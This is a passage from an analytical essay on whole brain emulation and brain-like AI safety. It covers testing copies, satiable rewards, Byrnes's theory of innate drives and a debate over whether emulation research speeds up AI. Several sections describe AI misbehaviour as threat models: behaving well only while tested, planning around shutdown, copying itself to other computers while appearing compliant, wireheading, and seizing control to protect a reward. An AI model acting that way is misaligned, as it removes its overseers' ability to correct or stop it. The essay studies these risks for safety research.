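Some of these traits could cause trouble. A person who avoids conflict might find it hard to refuse an owner who demanded something harmful. Feygin and colleagues also favour people who value achievement, because studies link that value to satisfaction with life. But a strong desire for personal success is a questionable trait in someone who may soon have a thousand copies. The studies looked at people living ordinary lives, so they provide little evidence of how anyone would handle being copied.

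The proposed procedure is more convincing. Candidates would volunteer, give informed consent and go through a long training period during which they could withdraw. Project staff and their families could not take part. The Human Genome Project applied the same rule to its own laboratories because employees might feel pressure to donate DNA. Candidates would also need to know whether they could ever have the copy switched off, since this might not be allowed once it counted as a separate person.

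Feygin and colleagues suggest a volunteer aged 21 to 65 and seem to expect that person to go on living alongside the copy. But the scanning methods in the previous section destroy the brain. No ethical project could use them on a healthy, contented 30-year-old, so the first person scanned would more likely be someone who had agreed to be scanned after death. That leaves far fewer candidates, and illness may already have changed their brains. The Carboncopies Foundation expects emulation to become closely tied to medicine and includes informed consent for patients in its ethical framework.

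Copying several people would be wiser than searching for one perfect person. Eth favours a group from different cultures. Its members could notice one another's faults, and no single temperament would dominate.

### Checking a copy that seems right on the first day

A copy with slightly wrong learning rules could seem normal on its first day and drift later, so engineers would have to prepare their tests before the scan. The volunteer might spend several weeks learning a new language and a new physical skill while researchers recorded how quickly she improved, what she forgot and how a bad night's sleep affected her. The copy would then learn similar material. If it forgot new words twice as fast as she had, something would be wrong with its learning rules, even if its conversation seemed normal.

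Tests of character are harder to design, because a copy that knew its future depended on the results would have a reason to behave well. Salamon and Shulman describe restarting the copy before each test, which would help because it could not remember the earlier ones. Engineers could offer it a bribe, restart it and then offer a larger one. They could also run it many times with tiny random differences to see how often it behaved badly.

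If the copy became cold or suspicious after six months, engineers would still have to find out why. Mineault and colleagues note that a copy may behave in unintended ways because its builders got some physical detail wrong or because it receives different inputs from the original. Even identical twins can lead very different lives. The copy might also be accurate, since the woman herself might have grown suspicious after six months in a data centre. Engineers could rerun the same months with slightly different learning rules, and if the copy's character changed greatly from run to run, they could not yet trust the model.

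Detecting rare failures would require a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a copy breaks down less than once in 100 years of its own experience, engineers would need about 300 years of that experience without a breakdown. A hundred copies running at five times normal speed could accumulate this in about seven months, at a cost of roughly 36 billion dollars. Each copy would have lived for only about three years, so the test would miss a fault that took ten years to develop. The result would also apply only to that person, in conditions like those of the trial.

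Operators could avoid most of this by restarting the copy from the same tested state every morning. They would then need to test only a single day of operation. Running that test a thousand times would cost about 330 million dollars and, if nothing went wrong, would indicate a chance of failure below about 0.3 per cent a day. But the copy would be limited to short tasks, like the frozen copy in the previous section.

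## Would a machine built on the brain's principles, without being a copy, be safe?

Nobody yet knows how to make such a machine safe, because its designers would have to supply the compassion that a copied person already has. They might reproduce the way a child learns and still leave out whatever makes most children care about other people. Some researchers think the right drives could make brain-like AI safer than other kinds of AI. Others, including one who used to hold that view, doubt that anyone will find those drives in time or that they would be enough.

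### The worst of both worlds

Bostrom argued in 2014 that brain-like AI would be more dangerous than either a copied brain or an AI that programmers design from scratch. He and most later writers call it "neuromorphic" AI, though the argument has nothing to do with chips. A copy of a kind person should be kind too, and programmers who design an AI from scratch might be able to prove something about how it will behave. A machine made from half-understood pieces of the brain would have neither advantage.

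Eth accepts this reasoning and draws it as a J-shaped curve. Expected safety falls as an AI's design comes to resemble the brain, because the AI gets messier and harder to align. It rises steeply close to an exact copy, because human values come with the design. LessWrong's *Neuromorphic AI*, a wiki entry on an online forum that discusses AI risk, gives the same two reasons for ranking brain-like AI as the least safe kind. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) accepts that a brain-like machine may lack a human's safeguards, but leaves open whether mathematical guarantees for other designs will ever deserve more trust.

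Eth's curve illustrates an argument and is not based on data. As the previous section noted, companies are not building the clean, provable kind of AI at its left end. The curve also assumes that a machine would gain human values only when the copy is almost complete. If compassion depends on a small part of the brain that engineers could imitate early, a machine could be quite unlike a brain and still be kind.

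### The case for giving it human drives

*Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017), by David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly, rejects the claim that brain-like AI is especially dangerous. Jilk and his co-authors argue that every AGI design is hard to verify as safe. To prove an AGI safe, its makers would have to show that none of its actions will do serious harm in a world too unpredictable to model. They would also face a mathematical obstacle, because no general method can work out what every possible program will eventually do.

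This is a good answer to anyone who hopes for a proof that an AGI will behave well, but it is less convincing about narrower guarantees, such as a proof that a system cannot read certain files. Programmers might be able to prove that about a clean design but not about a tangle of brain-like parts.

Jilk and his co-authors also think that human psychology gives brain-like AI a safety advantage. People have long experience of how hunger, loneliness and curiosity affect behaviour, and engineers could compare the machine's inner signals with a brain's. If a machine with a humanlike desire for approval began to flatter its operators, a psychologist would recognise the problem. *Position Paper* (2025) likewise argues that expectations about AGI safety should draw much more on animal and human intelligence, the only general intelligence that exists. But the comparison is less reliable the less the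 machine resembles a human. Humans cannot rewrite their own brains, so human experience is a poor guide to what a familiar drive would do in a machine that can rewrite itself.

The drives that Jilk and his co-authors recommend include caregiving, affiliation and cooperation. A child learns language and much else partly because she wants other people's attention, so they suspect that a machine would need some social drives to become intelligent at all. They therefore question the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal. A brain-like learner probably does need some inborn drives, at least curiosity. But it could be interested in people without caring about them, as con artists are, and some highly capable people have very little compassion.

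The plan also includes a good upbringing, in which the machine would meet many different people, most of them kind, and learn from moral examples. *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself* proposes rearing it much like a human child, on the grounds that no formula could capture human interests. *A Multidimensional Approach to Raising Good Robots* combines brain-like hardware, a body and gradual development with prosocial goals. Such an upbringing depends on first giving the machine the right drives. Children respond to kindness because they are born with drives that make it matter to them. A machine without those drives could have the same upbringing and learn how kind people tend to behave without coming to care about kindness.

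### A reward that runs out

The most concrete proposal in the 2017 paper is satiation. A hungry person who eats soon stops wanting food, and a machine's rewards could fade in the same way. In the paper's example, this would prevent an AI that wants paperclips from turning everything it can reach into them.

A simple formula shows how it could work. Let the machine's reward for owning *n* paperclips be:

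R(n) = 1 − e^(−n/k)

Here *k* sets how quickly the machine has had enough. If *k* is 100, the reward climbs fast and then levels off just below 1:

| Paperclips | Total reward | Extra reward from the next 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.632 |
| 100 | 0.632 | 0.233 |
| 200 | 0.865 | 0.086 |
| 500 | 0.993 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.99995 | 0.00003 |

If the effort of making another 100 clips subtracts 0.01 units of reward, the machine stops at 500 clips. Without that penalty, each new clip would still add a tiny amount of reward, and the machine would have no reason to stop.

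Satiation also makes the machine less willing to gamble. Suppose it has 500 clips and estimates a 2 per cent chance that someone will take them away before it collects its reward. Its expected reward is 0.98 × 0.993, or about 0.973. It could instead try to seize control of everything around it. Success would bring a billion clips that nobody could take away, and failure would leave it with none. A machine whose reward was simply the number of clips would try this even if its chance of success were one in two million. The satiable machine would try only if it thought its chance of success was above 97.3 per cent.

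That is a large improvement as long as people can resist. A machine far more capable than its owners might well be 99 per cent confident, and the 2 per cent risk would then be a reason to act. Removing the risk would be worth about three times as much to it as doubling its stock of clips. If its appetite returned every day, as hunger does, it would have years of future rewards to protect, just as people fill their freezers even when they have just eaten.

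Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, describe a more extreme case. A machine that could edit its own reward system might set the reward to its maximum and leave it there, which researchers call wireheading. It would then need only to keep itself running. Eliminating people would be the only certain way to stop them from interfering, so even a machine with no other goals could threaten everyone.

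### Herd's change of mind

*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, a later chapter by the same four researchers, shows how hard it would be to keep human-like motives stable. People acquire new goals by association. For example, someone who wants money for what it buys ends up wanting it for its own sake. This makes people flexible, but Herd and colleagues point out that it also leads them to collect stamps while their neighbours go hungry.

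Programmers could try to prevent this drift by fixing the machine's goals in code, but the machine would keep learning, and a fixed goal can come to mean something new. A machine that set out to make people happy might help them in ordinary ways at first and later conclude that forcing heroin on them works better. Human values seem to resist this kind of change because they can persist without the reasoning that first supported them. A Christian who loses her faith, for example, may well go on helping the poor. Herd and colleagues therefore thought that copying human motivation looked easier and safer than writing goals by hand, except that a machine with human-like motives might be more tempted to wirehead. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI risk, recommended a $98,400 grant for Herd to study the stability of such motives, according to its *AI Safety Research*.

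Herd has since written that he no longer thinks the 2017 paper's approach is adequate, even for an AGI that is fairly human-like. He thinks such a machine probably won't have human social instincts, because they are so hard to reverse-engineer. He also argues that people who have these instincts are not well aligned outside the societies they live in, and an AGI would not live in one.

His examples are genocide and slavery. Some people who start such movements are psychopaths. Many others are ordinary people who talk themselves into false beliefs about the victims, partly so they can keep thinking of themselves as good. Others know better but go along because they fear for their families.

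The point about society is the more serious of his two reasons, because it would still hold even if somebody worked out the instincts. It also applies to copied people. Social drives still have some use, since a machine without them would lack even the restraint that most people show most of the time. But a machine with ordinary human feelings could be dangerous once nobody could punish or shame it.

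### Byrnes's two subsystems

Herd cites the work of Steven Byrnes as the main attempt to understand those instincts. Byrnes told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that he is a physicist who taught himself neuroscience. He sets out his theory in a 15-part series, which he revised in June 2026 and summarises in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*.

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), starts with no useful knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem deep inside the brain, contains our evolved drives. It makes pain feel bad, and food feel good when the body needs it.

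In *Two subsystems*, the third post of the series, Byrnes compares people with squirrels. Both have a cortex that learns in roughly the same way, yet squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to win others' respect. His explanation, which he admits is oversimplified, is that a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn and a person's rewards high status.

The child at the hot stove shows how the two parts would work together:

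1. Before the accident, her learning subsystem has formed a pattern that stands for the stove, because this helps it to predict what she will see.
2. She touches the stove. Nerves in her hand carry the heat signal to her steering subsystem, which responds with an inborn signal that something bad has happened.
3. Her learning subsystem links that signal to what she was seeing and thinking at the time.
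4. The next time she thinks of touching the stove, the thought brings a prediction of pain with it, and she drops the plan.

A textbook learning rule gives the arithmetic. Let *V* be how good or bad an action seems, *R* the reward or punishment that follows it, and α the speed of learning:

new V = V + α(R − V)

If α is 0.5 and a burn counts as −10, the value of touching the stove goes from 0 to −5 after one burn and to −7.5 after two. The brain's rule is certainly more complicated, and Byrnes says nobody yet fully understands how the brain learns and plans.

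Learned values of this kind can become attached to the wrong thing. A boy who eats mushrooms and then gets carsick on a winding road may hate mushrooms for years.

The same rule applies to comforting a friend who is crying. On Byrnes's theory, the steering subsystem in most people makes the friend's relief rewarding. If that reward is 4, the value of comforting her rises to 2, then 3, then 3.5. If a machine's designers copy the learning rule but leave out the drive that makes relief rewarding, the reward is always 0 and the value stays at 0, however many people the machine comforts.

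Such a machine could still learn what makes people cry, what calms them and how they treat those who help. It might comfort people skilfully whenever this led to something else it wanted, such as a better rating from its owners, and it would stop once the rating no longer mattered. This is why Byrnes thinks a machine could have a humanlike intellect and not care whether its programmers live or die. The programmers will be able to write whatever reward function they like, and he expects radically nonhuman motives by default.

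Byrnes gives several arguments that kindness starts in the steering subsystem rather than emerging from intelligence. If programmers set the reward to zero in MuZero, a program that teaches itself to play games, it will make random moves forever and never develop a goal of its own. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, and others that control aggression. Byrnes also cites David Hume's argument that facts about how the world is cannot by themselves establish how it ought to be.

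The argument from MuZero is strong within its scope, since a system that learns only from rewards has to get its values from them. The rodent studies are good evidence about rodents, but a person's sense of justice is very different from a mouse's care for its pups. Byrnes fully expects the same pattern in humans, and he may be right, but a few groups of cells might only start a process that depends on a great deal of learning and culture.

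### Why programmers can't simply add compassion

A drive has to detect what it rewards. Hunger is fairly easy to detect because the body can measure its own sugar and fat. A friend's grief is harder because no sensor measures it. The machine would represent that grief somewhere among millions of unlabelled patterns it had learned for itself, and its programmers could not know in advance which ones to reward.

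Designers could reward a simple signal, such as the sight of smiling faces. The machine might then learn to help people, but it might instead learn to drug them or to look at photographs of smiles. A baby's genes can't contain a description of the friends she will make at school, yet she can come to care about them, so evolution has produced some solution to the same problem. Byrnes has proposed ways the brain might do this, but in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he still calls writing code that leads to good social motives an unsolved problem.

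He would still copy human drives because, if people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AGI probably can too. If people can't, he says, humanity is in trouble either way. Herd's remarks about society suggest a gap in this argument. People may be able to bring about a good future only because millions of them, none much more powerful than the rest, keep one another in check.

### Does the cortex really learn from scratch?

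Byrnes's theory depends on the cortex having almost no inborn knowledge, a claim on which neuroscientists and psychologists disagree. Byrnes counts many modellers of neural networks on his side, including O'Reilly, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, though much of his list is his own guess about what people would say. O'Reilly points to 1991 work by Morton and Johnson on babies, who turn towards faces almost from birth. Morton and Johnson attributed this to older structures beneath the cortex, which direct the baby's eyes to faces while the cortex learns to tell them apart.

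The size of the human genome offers some support. The genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or one for every 28,000 synapses in the brain. That is too few to list the cortex's connections one by one. But a short set of instructions can produce useful wiring. A fly's genome is much smaller, and it builds the feeding circuits that Shiu and colleagues modelled.

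Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think that evolution equipped the mind with many specialised abilities, and Byrnes expects them to disagree strongly with him. Other critics compare the cortex to a neural network that evolution has already trained and that experience only has to adjust. Plasticity doesn't settle the dispute, because something can change without learning from scratch, as a turnstile counter does with every visitor. Byrnes accepts that the steering subsystem also has some plasticity.

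The danger he describes depends little on whether the cortex starts blank or with inborn social knowledge. If it starts blank, a machine built on its learning method will have no compassion unless someone adds a drive for it. Inborn social knowledge would not help a machine that borrows only the learning method, because the machine would not inherit that knowledge. His proposed solution depends more on the answer, because if evolution spread human kindness through the cortex, reverse-engineering the hypothalamus and brainstem will recover only part of it.

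### Could its makers correct it later?

Today, when an AI trained by rewards does the wrong thing, researchers switch it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to work well for some time and then fail, possibly with no chance to recover. A machine that plans well enough will plan around its own shutdown, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might appear to behave perfectly while copying itself to other computers.

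This argument assumes that the machine has goals for how the world will be weeks or years from now. Staying switched on and gaining resources usually help achieve such goals, whatever they are, which researchers call instrumental convergence. People also care about things other than future outcomes, such as keeping a promise regardless of the consequences, and human societies still built science and a world economy. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI could have a similar mixture of motives and still be useful, but says researchers don't yet know how to give it one.

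A careful upbringing would probably wear off. Byrnes compares it to raising a child who later moves to a distant city and finds that other habits suit her better. The learning rule above gives the same result. If the machine's teachers reward sharing until its value reaches 8, and the machine then works somewhere that sharing earns it nothing, the value falls to 4, then 2, then 1, with α at 0.5. People don't always forget so quickly, as the former Christian shows, and many adults keep their parents' morals for life. But that may be because their inborn drives keep rewarding decent behaviour.

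Byrnes supports research into reading a machine's intentions by looking inside it, but doubts that this would be enough by itself. The machine would have millions of learned concepts, some as hard to put into words as a good salesman's instincts, and they would keep changing as it worked. A company that stopped its machine every day to examine it could lose business to one that didn't.

Large language models usually follow instructions sensibly, but Byrnes argues that this does not make such worries out of date. He says the models get most of their ability, and much of their good behaviour, from imitating what people write, whereas a brain-like AGI would get its aims from rewards and lack this safeguard. The difference has narrowed, because companies now train language models with rewards as well. But if Byrnes is broadly right, the lack of this safeguard is a better reason to call a brain-like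 machine unusually dangerous than a comparison with clean designs that nobody has built.

### What else could AI take from the brain?

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, the 2024 roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, looks for useful parts of the brain without copying its faults. Mineault and colleagues note that people wage war, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate. They want to take only certain properties, such as reliable perception and the ability to cooperate. They evaluate eight proposals and sort them by the safety problem each would address:

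| Proposal | Safety problem |
|---|---|
| Model the senses and build their reliability into AI | Robustness |
| Fine-tune AI on recordings of brain activity | Specification and robustness |
| Work out what the brain's reward functions are | Specification |
| Train AI through stages like those of evolution | Specification |
| Build better models of how people reason | Assurance and simulation |
| Study the inside of AI with neuroscience methods | Assurance |
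| Simulate a brain and body from recordings and behaviour | Simulation |
| Simulate a brain in biological detail | Simulation |

Robustness means coping safely with surprises. Specification means getting an AI to do what people mean, not just what they literally ask for. Assurance means checking that the AI works as intended. Simulation means reproducing a human mind together with whatever makes it safe.

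The proposal about the senses is the most developed. The Transmitter article *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, by one of the roadmap's co-authors, illustrates the problem with a photograph of a pet dog. An AI system correctly identified the dog as a chihuahua, but after someone added a faint pattern of noise invisible to people, the system classified it as a microwave with high confidence. More data and computing power have not solved this problem, so it would be useful to know why human vision is so much harder to fool.

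That knowledge would make an AI more reliable but not kinder. A machine with bad aims might even be more dangerous if nobody could trick it. Mineault and colleagues say they prefer methods that improve safety without greatly increasing what AI can do, but better perception somewhat increases both safety and capability.

The work on reward functions is much closer to what Byrnes and the 2017 paper need, but less advanced. Mineault and colleagues order their eight proposals from the most concrete to the most conceptual, with this one towards the end, and describe many of them as embryonic. They think detailed simulation of a whole brain is probably many years away and would use computers very inefficiently. They recommend working at every level, from cells up to the tasks the brain performs, because nobody can yet say which of its properties matter for safety.

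The essay in The Transmitter acknowledges that neuroscientists cannot yet explain how the brain balances competing rewards or how people simulate one another's minds in order to cooperate. Designers would need to understand the first to build satiable rewards and the second to build social drives.

Since 2024, progress has been clearest in brain mapping. Zanichelli and Arkhipov, who co-wrote the roadmap, later worked on the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, and the map of the male fly's nervous system followed in September 2026. Research on drives has moved more slowly. In 2025, Byrnes called for a new field of "reward function design" because AI researchers had spent far more effort on maximising rewards than on deciding what to reward. In his latest revision, he still describes the field as tiny, with only a few interesting ideas, including rewards for curiosity and methods that infer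 people's goals from their behaviour.

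## Could research toward brain copies make other AI more dangerous?

Research toward brain copies could make other AI more dangerous if researchers learned enough about the brain to improve that AI but not enough to copy a person. Someone who worked out the learning rules of human synapses could build them into a machine with no human feelings, years before anyone finished a copy. Current brain research has probably sped up AI very little. A project that came close to copying a human would be more worrying, because its researchers would have to discover much of what AI developers could use.

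Bostrom raised this worry in 2014 in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation. He predicted that engineers would produce "a distorted human-ish mind" before they could make an accurate copy. He thought their work would probably lead to brain-like AI even earlier, and he considered that the most dangerous kind of AI.

### Why a half-finished copy might do harm

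In 2026 a critic of brain emulation research turned the worry into a full argument in an online essay. The critic would welcome a finished copy and objects only to the research needed to make one. The argument runs as follows:

1. A faithful copy of a human mind would help a great deal. It could make itself smarter and perhaps stop other AI from killing everyone.
2. Making such a copy is very hard, so most projects will stall along the way.
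3. Any project that makes real progress will produce partial brain emulations first.
4. AI developers will use those partial results to make their own systems more capable.
5. Most of the ways in which the research could achieve anything are therefore harmful.

The critic says that solving 5 to 95 per cent of the problems would be bad, and that only a nearly complete solution would be good. These percentages are illustrative, not measured.

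The first premise may be too optimistic. One reader replied that a few greatly enhanced copies would have enormous power over everyone else, and that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well. If that is right, success would be less valuable and the case against the research stronger.

The second premise has good support. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons calls human-scale emulation within our lifetime "a monumental task". *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* quotes his optimistic estimates of about a billion dollars for a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human one by the late 2040s. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer.

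The third premise is nearly certain if "partial emulation" means any working model of part of a brain, because some parts of the brain are much easier to reach or model than others. To skip the partial stage, a project would need something like a scanner that produced no data until its development was 95 per cent complete, then produced all of it at once.

But a partial emulation is dangerous only if it contains something AI developers want. The fly model that predicts feeding is a partial emulation, and it has not noticeably advanced AI. The critic is thinking of more powerful results, such as an accurate model of how a single human neuron changes over days of learning.

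The fourth premise is therefore the most doubtful. If a laboratory made a working model of a mouse's brain that learned as a mouse does, the critic expects that an AI company could enlarge the cortex many times and train it on whatever the company wanted. Enlarging the whole brain a thousandfold would give it about 70 billion neurons, close to the human total. Another reader answered that an emulated mouse would never become superintelligent, however long it ran. That may be true, but the critic is worried about what other people would build from it. Nobody knows whether an enlarged mouse cortex could learn mathematics, and a neuron count is weak evidence that it could.

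The same reader also argued that AI companies are improving their systems quickly without studying the brain, so a leak would hardly matter. The critic persuasively replied that a copied person could rescue humanity from AI only by doing something that existing AI cannot do. Researchers would have to get that ability into a computer before they finished the copy, and AI developers could take it then.

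This answer doesn't cover a copy that might be valuable only because people could trust it, since trustworthiness would not make a rival's AI more capable. But running a copy would cost 68,000 dollars an hour by the earlier estimate, and hiring ordinary trustworthy people costs far less, so a copy would probably need unusual abilities too to be worth the money.

### When would the research be worth the risk?

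The argument comes down to a comparison of two gambles. Let *s* be the chance that a project fully succeeds and *B* the benefit if it does. Let *q* be the chance that it produces only partial results that AI developers can use, and *H* the harm that follows. If every other outcome counts as zero, the research pays only when:

sB > qH

A successful project also goes through the partial stage, so *B* has to be the benefit minus any harm done along the way.

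Suppose, purely for illustration, that a finished copy would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by 20 percentage points and that partial results would raise it by 2 points:

| Chance of full success (*s*) | Chance of partial results only (*q*) | Expected benefit, in points | Expected harm, in points | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 2.0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 5% | 40% | 1.0 | 0.8 | Barely |
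| 2% | 40% | 0.4 | 0.8 | No |
| 2% | 10% | 0.4 | 0.2 | Yes |

A low chance of success doesn't rule a project out. The one in the last row will almost certainly fail, but it is still worth trying because it probably won't produce anything useful to AI developers.

*B* cannot exceed the total risk, since a copy cannot remove more risk than exists. Someone who puts the total risk at 20 points and thinks partial results are 20 times as likely as full success should support the research only if partial results would add less than one point of risk.

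The harm could also be smaller than the critic expects, or partial results could do some good. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that neuroscience aimed at copying people might be useful long before anyone finished a copy, for example by leading to a fast connection between brains and computers, which might help with alignment.

Both *H* and *B* also depend on when AGI arrives. If it arrives before the partial results do, they can't speed it up, so *H* is close to zero. But the finished copy will also be late, so *B* shrinks too. Copies have time to help mainly if AI progress stalls or governments pause it, which is also when a new idea from the brain would be most useful to AI developers. The critic goes further and says that emulation research during a pause would be AGI research that the pause had failed to stop.

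The critic allows some exceptions. For example, another brain project, such as the start-up Flourish, might discover the brain's learning methods first but not yet have built a dangerous AI. An emulation project would then have little left to reveal, and racing to finish a copy might make sense.

### Could a project avoid giving anything away?

The critic thinks it implausible that a project could keep everything secret until the copy was running, because the task would take many years and many specialists. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that building the microscopes and processing the tissue for a one-year human scan would take 1,500 to 4,000 full-time workers at its peak. Some of them would leave for other jobs. Even a rumour that a method worked would help competitors, because they would know which approach to try. A government might keep such a project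 secret for a few years, but probably not for the decades that Schons's estimates allow for.

Another idea is for a team to scan a whole brain and run the copy without trying to understand it, publishing nothing if the copy fails. The critic replies that a team with the tools to copy a whole brain could also copy a small piece of cortex, and so could anyone else who obtained those tools. In practice the team would have to build and test small pieces anyway, because it would check that a single neuron worked before the whole brain was ready.

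Byrnes worries less about copying a brain without understanding it because he thinks that approach is hopeless. He adds that even the fastest modern computer could not simulate every transistor in his Pong chip in real time. Large language models also support his view, since researchers can read every connection in one and still don't understand how it thinks. A brain scan could be just as puzzling. But a company could use a piece of cortex without understanding it, as long as the piece improved with training.

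The knowledge that would make a copy powerful would also be dangerous to share. A more modest project would make a frozen copy, which never learns. The critic accepts that this would reveal less of that knowledge, but thinks such a copy would be about as useful as a language model, which people already have.

The most tempting shortcut is to fill the gaps with machine learning. For example, engineers copying the woman who burned her hand on the stove as a child might have her wiring but not her brain's learning rules. They could put in an artificial rule and adjust it until the copy performed well.

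Engineers can measure the copy's performance much more easily than its likeness to the woman. They can check thousands of times whether it has solved an equation, but they have far fewer ways to check whether it has learned from a quarrel with its sister as she would have. So the training would tend to make the copy more capable without making it more like her. It might seem like her for half a minute and then gradually become somebody else, or something that isn't much like a person. The team would also have shown AI companies how to turn a partial copy into a useful machine.

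This is the critic's most convincing objection, because the shortcut weakens the main reason for trusting a copy. Engineers could reduce the problem by training the artificial rule on records of how people learn and forget. That would help with vocabulary or typing, where good records exist, but much less with loyalty or remorse.

### Byrnes's case for mapping the wiring

Byrnes (2023) had already defended one part of this research, connectomics (the mapping of a brain's wiring), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*. He hoped that nobody would work out the cortex's methods soon, but he favoured better maps of the brain. He and the critic debated the point in the comments on the critic's later essay.

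They agreed on a good deal from the start. If someone announced a plan to copy a human brain and gave no details, Byrnes would guess that the work would do more harm than good, though he holds this view weakly. But he objects to judging the whole field at once. He wants to know what each project would reveal and whether anyone would need that knowledge to build AGI.

He thinks the answer favours research into the innate drives in the steering subsystem. He says the subsystem contains a few thousand small groups of neurons with peculiar jobs, such as tracking loneliness, and that laboratories work out about ten of these groups a year. At that pace, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A wiring map could show researchers which groups to study first, though it would not point to the source of compassion.

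AI developers don't need to understand human drives to build a powerful machine, because a machine can learn to pursue almost any reward they choose. Byrnes concludes that research on these drives would add little to AI's abilities, and that nobody will discover them by accident while building AGI, so someone has to look for them on purpose.

In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose this kind of research. They point out that existing maps of mammal cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. They think those structures could help people design better rewards for AI.

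A map of the whole brain would include the cortex, and the danger would come from that part of the map. Byrnes thinks it would reveal little new about the cortex. Scientists have published thousands of studies of the cortex's circuits, and he believes that much the same circuit repeats throughout it, so researchers can learn nearly as much from a small sample as from the whole. A map also records the brain at a single moment, so it might show what an animal knows but not how the animal works out something new.

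That last point is the best part of his case. Innate drives are largely built into the wiring, so a snapshot should capture many of them, but learning is a change over time, which a snapshot captures less well. The same reasoning counts against tiny probes placed among living neurons, which Eth argues could improve safety by favouring brain copies over brain-like AI. Probes that recorded neurons as they learned would reveal much more about the cortex's methods than a map would, so they look riskier by Byrnes's test.

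### The critic's reply

The critic wasn't persuaded, mainly because of how similar promises have turned out. Many researchers have said their work would speed up AI slightly and help alignment a lot, and both sides of this debate think the results have often been bad. Funders could not tell the good projects from the bad ones. The critic compares them to used-car buyers, who should shop elsewhere if they can't tell which car on the lot is good, even if they know there is one.

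Byrnes replied that this is an overreaction, and that people should examine each argument instead of dismissing them all. He said the risk of speeding up AI should weigh heavily against research but not always rule it out. He also pointed out that the critic had once co-written a theoretical paper that broke the critic's rule. The critic agreed that they probably should not have published it.

The critic also doubts that harmless research could solve the problem, because work that avoids the question of how intelligence works probably won't explain why a mind keeps its values as it becomes much smarter. Byrnes thinks such an explanation is too much to ask for. He argues that every generation hands the world to successors whose decisions it can't predict, and nobody calls that a failure. The critic replied that those successors are human, so we already know roughly what they care about.

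The underlying disagreement is about strategy. The critic mostly wants to delay AGI, and would accept very little research that might bring it closer. Byrnes doubts that anyone can delay it forever, since that would mean stopping basic AI research everywhere on Earth, so he wants slow projects to start now. He imagines a basic map of a human brain in about 2040 or 2050, followed by years of work to make sense of it.

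Byrnes is more convincing than the critic about maps of the deep brain, where the benefit is specific and AI developers have little to gain. His case for mapping the whole human brain is weaker because it depends on his view that the cortex is fairly uniform. Some scientists dispute that view, and the critic suspects that human cortex may hold useful surprises that mouse cortex does not. Still, the critic leans slightly toward thinking that mapping by itself does more good than harm. Their agreement about projects that aim at a complete human copy matters more, because it does not depend on who is right about maps.

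### Would the research speed up AI by only a day?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* takes a much calmer view of the danger. It estimates that spending 100 million dollars on emulation research before AGI would make AGI arrive about one day sooner. The calculation has two inputs. One is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, and the other is the share of relevant neuroscience that the money would pay for:

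days gained = 365 × (neuroscience's share of AI progress) × (investment ÷ annual spending on relevant neuroscience)

The number of years until AGI does not affect the result. A longer wait gives neuroscience more time to contribute, but it also makes the 100 million dollars a smaller part of the total, and these two effects cancel.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
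| Investment as a share of annual spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Days gained | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

The memo's author worked out these rough figures with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The spending figure is inconsistent. This calculation uses 1 to 2 billion dollars a year, an earlier paragraph uses 2 to 4 billion, and the main text gives about half a billion for all basic neuroscience. The inconsistency makes little difference to the result. With a 3 per cent share of AI progress, spending of half a billion to 4 billion dollars gives between a quarter of a day and about two days.

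A more serious problem is that the formula treats every dollar of neuroscience as equally likely to help AI. A project that studied how human synapses learn would be far more likely to help than one that studied how fish balance. The memo does consider a sudden breakthrough, with a 20 per cent chance per decade that neuroscience finds something that saves AI developers five years. But it still gives the project only an average share of that chance, which comes to about 1 in 700. Changing these assumptions changes the result a great deal:

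| Assumption | AGI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 0.8 days |
| Possible breakthrough, average project | 2.6 days |
| Possible breakthrough, project ten times as likely as average to find it | 26 days |
| Central estimate, but the project spends $20 billion | about 150 days |

The last row matters because 100 million dollars would not pay for a human emulation, while 20 billion is within Schons's optimistic range. Multiplying the estimate by 200 is crude, but it shows that the one-day figure applies to a small early investment and not to the whole project.

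Losing a day is not obviously negligible either. The memo estimates that the same 100 million dollars would reduce catastrophic risk by about 3 in a million. Suppose an extra year of preparation before AGI would lower the risk by one percentage point. Losing 0.8 days would then raise the risk by about 21 in a million, seven times the benefit. By the memo's own figures, the investment is slightly harmful on balance if an extra year would lower the risk by more than about a seventh of a percentage point.

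The critic's view and the memo's estimate are closer than they seem, because the estimate averages over many projects that will probably achieve little, while the critic is describing what happens if one of them comes close to succeeding. The memo also rates emulation research as poor value for making AI safer. Its most hopeful scenario requires a worldwide halt to AI development, and the critic would want emulation research stopped most of all during such a halt.

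### What has AI taken from the brain so far?

The 3 per cent figure rests partly on history. The memo lists 20 important innovations in AI and judges how much each owed to neuroscience:

| Debt to neuroscience | Number | Innovations |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | The neural network (1958); convolutional networks for images (1989) |
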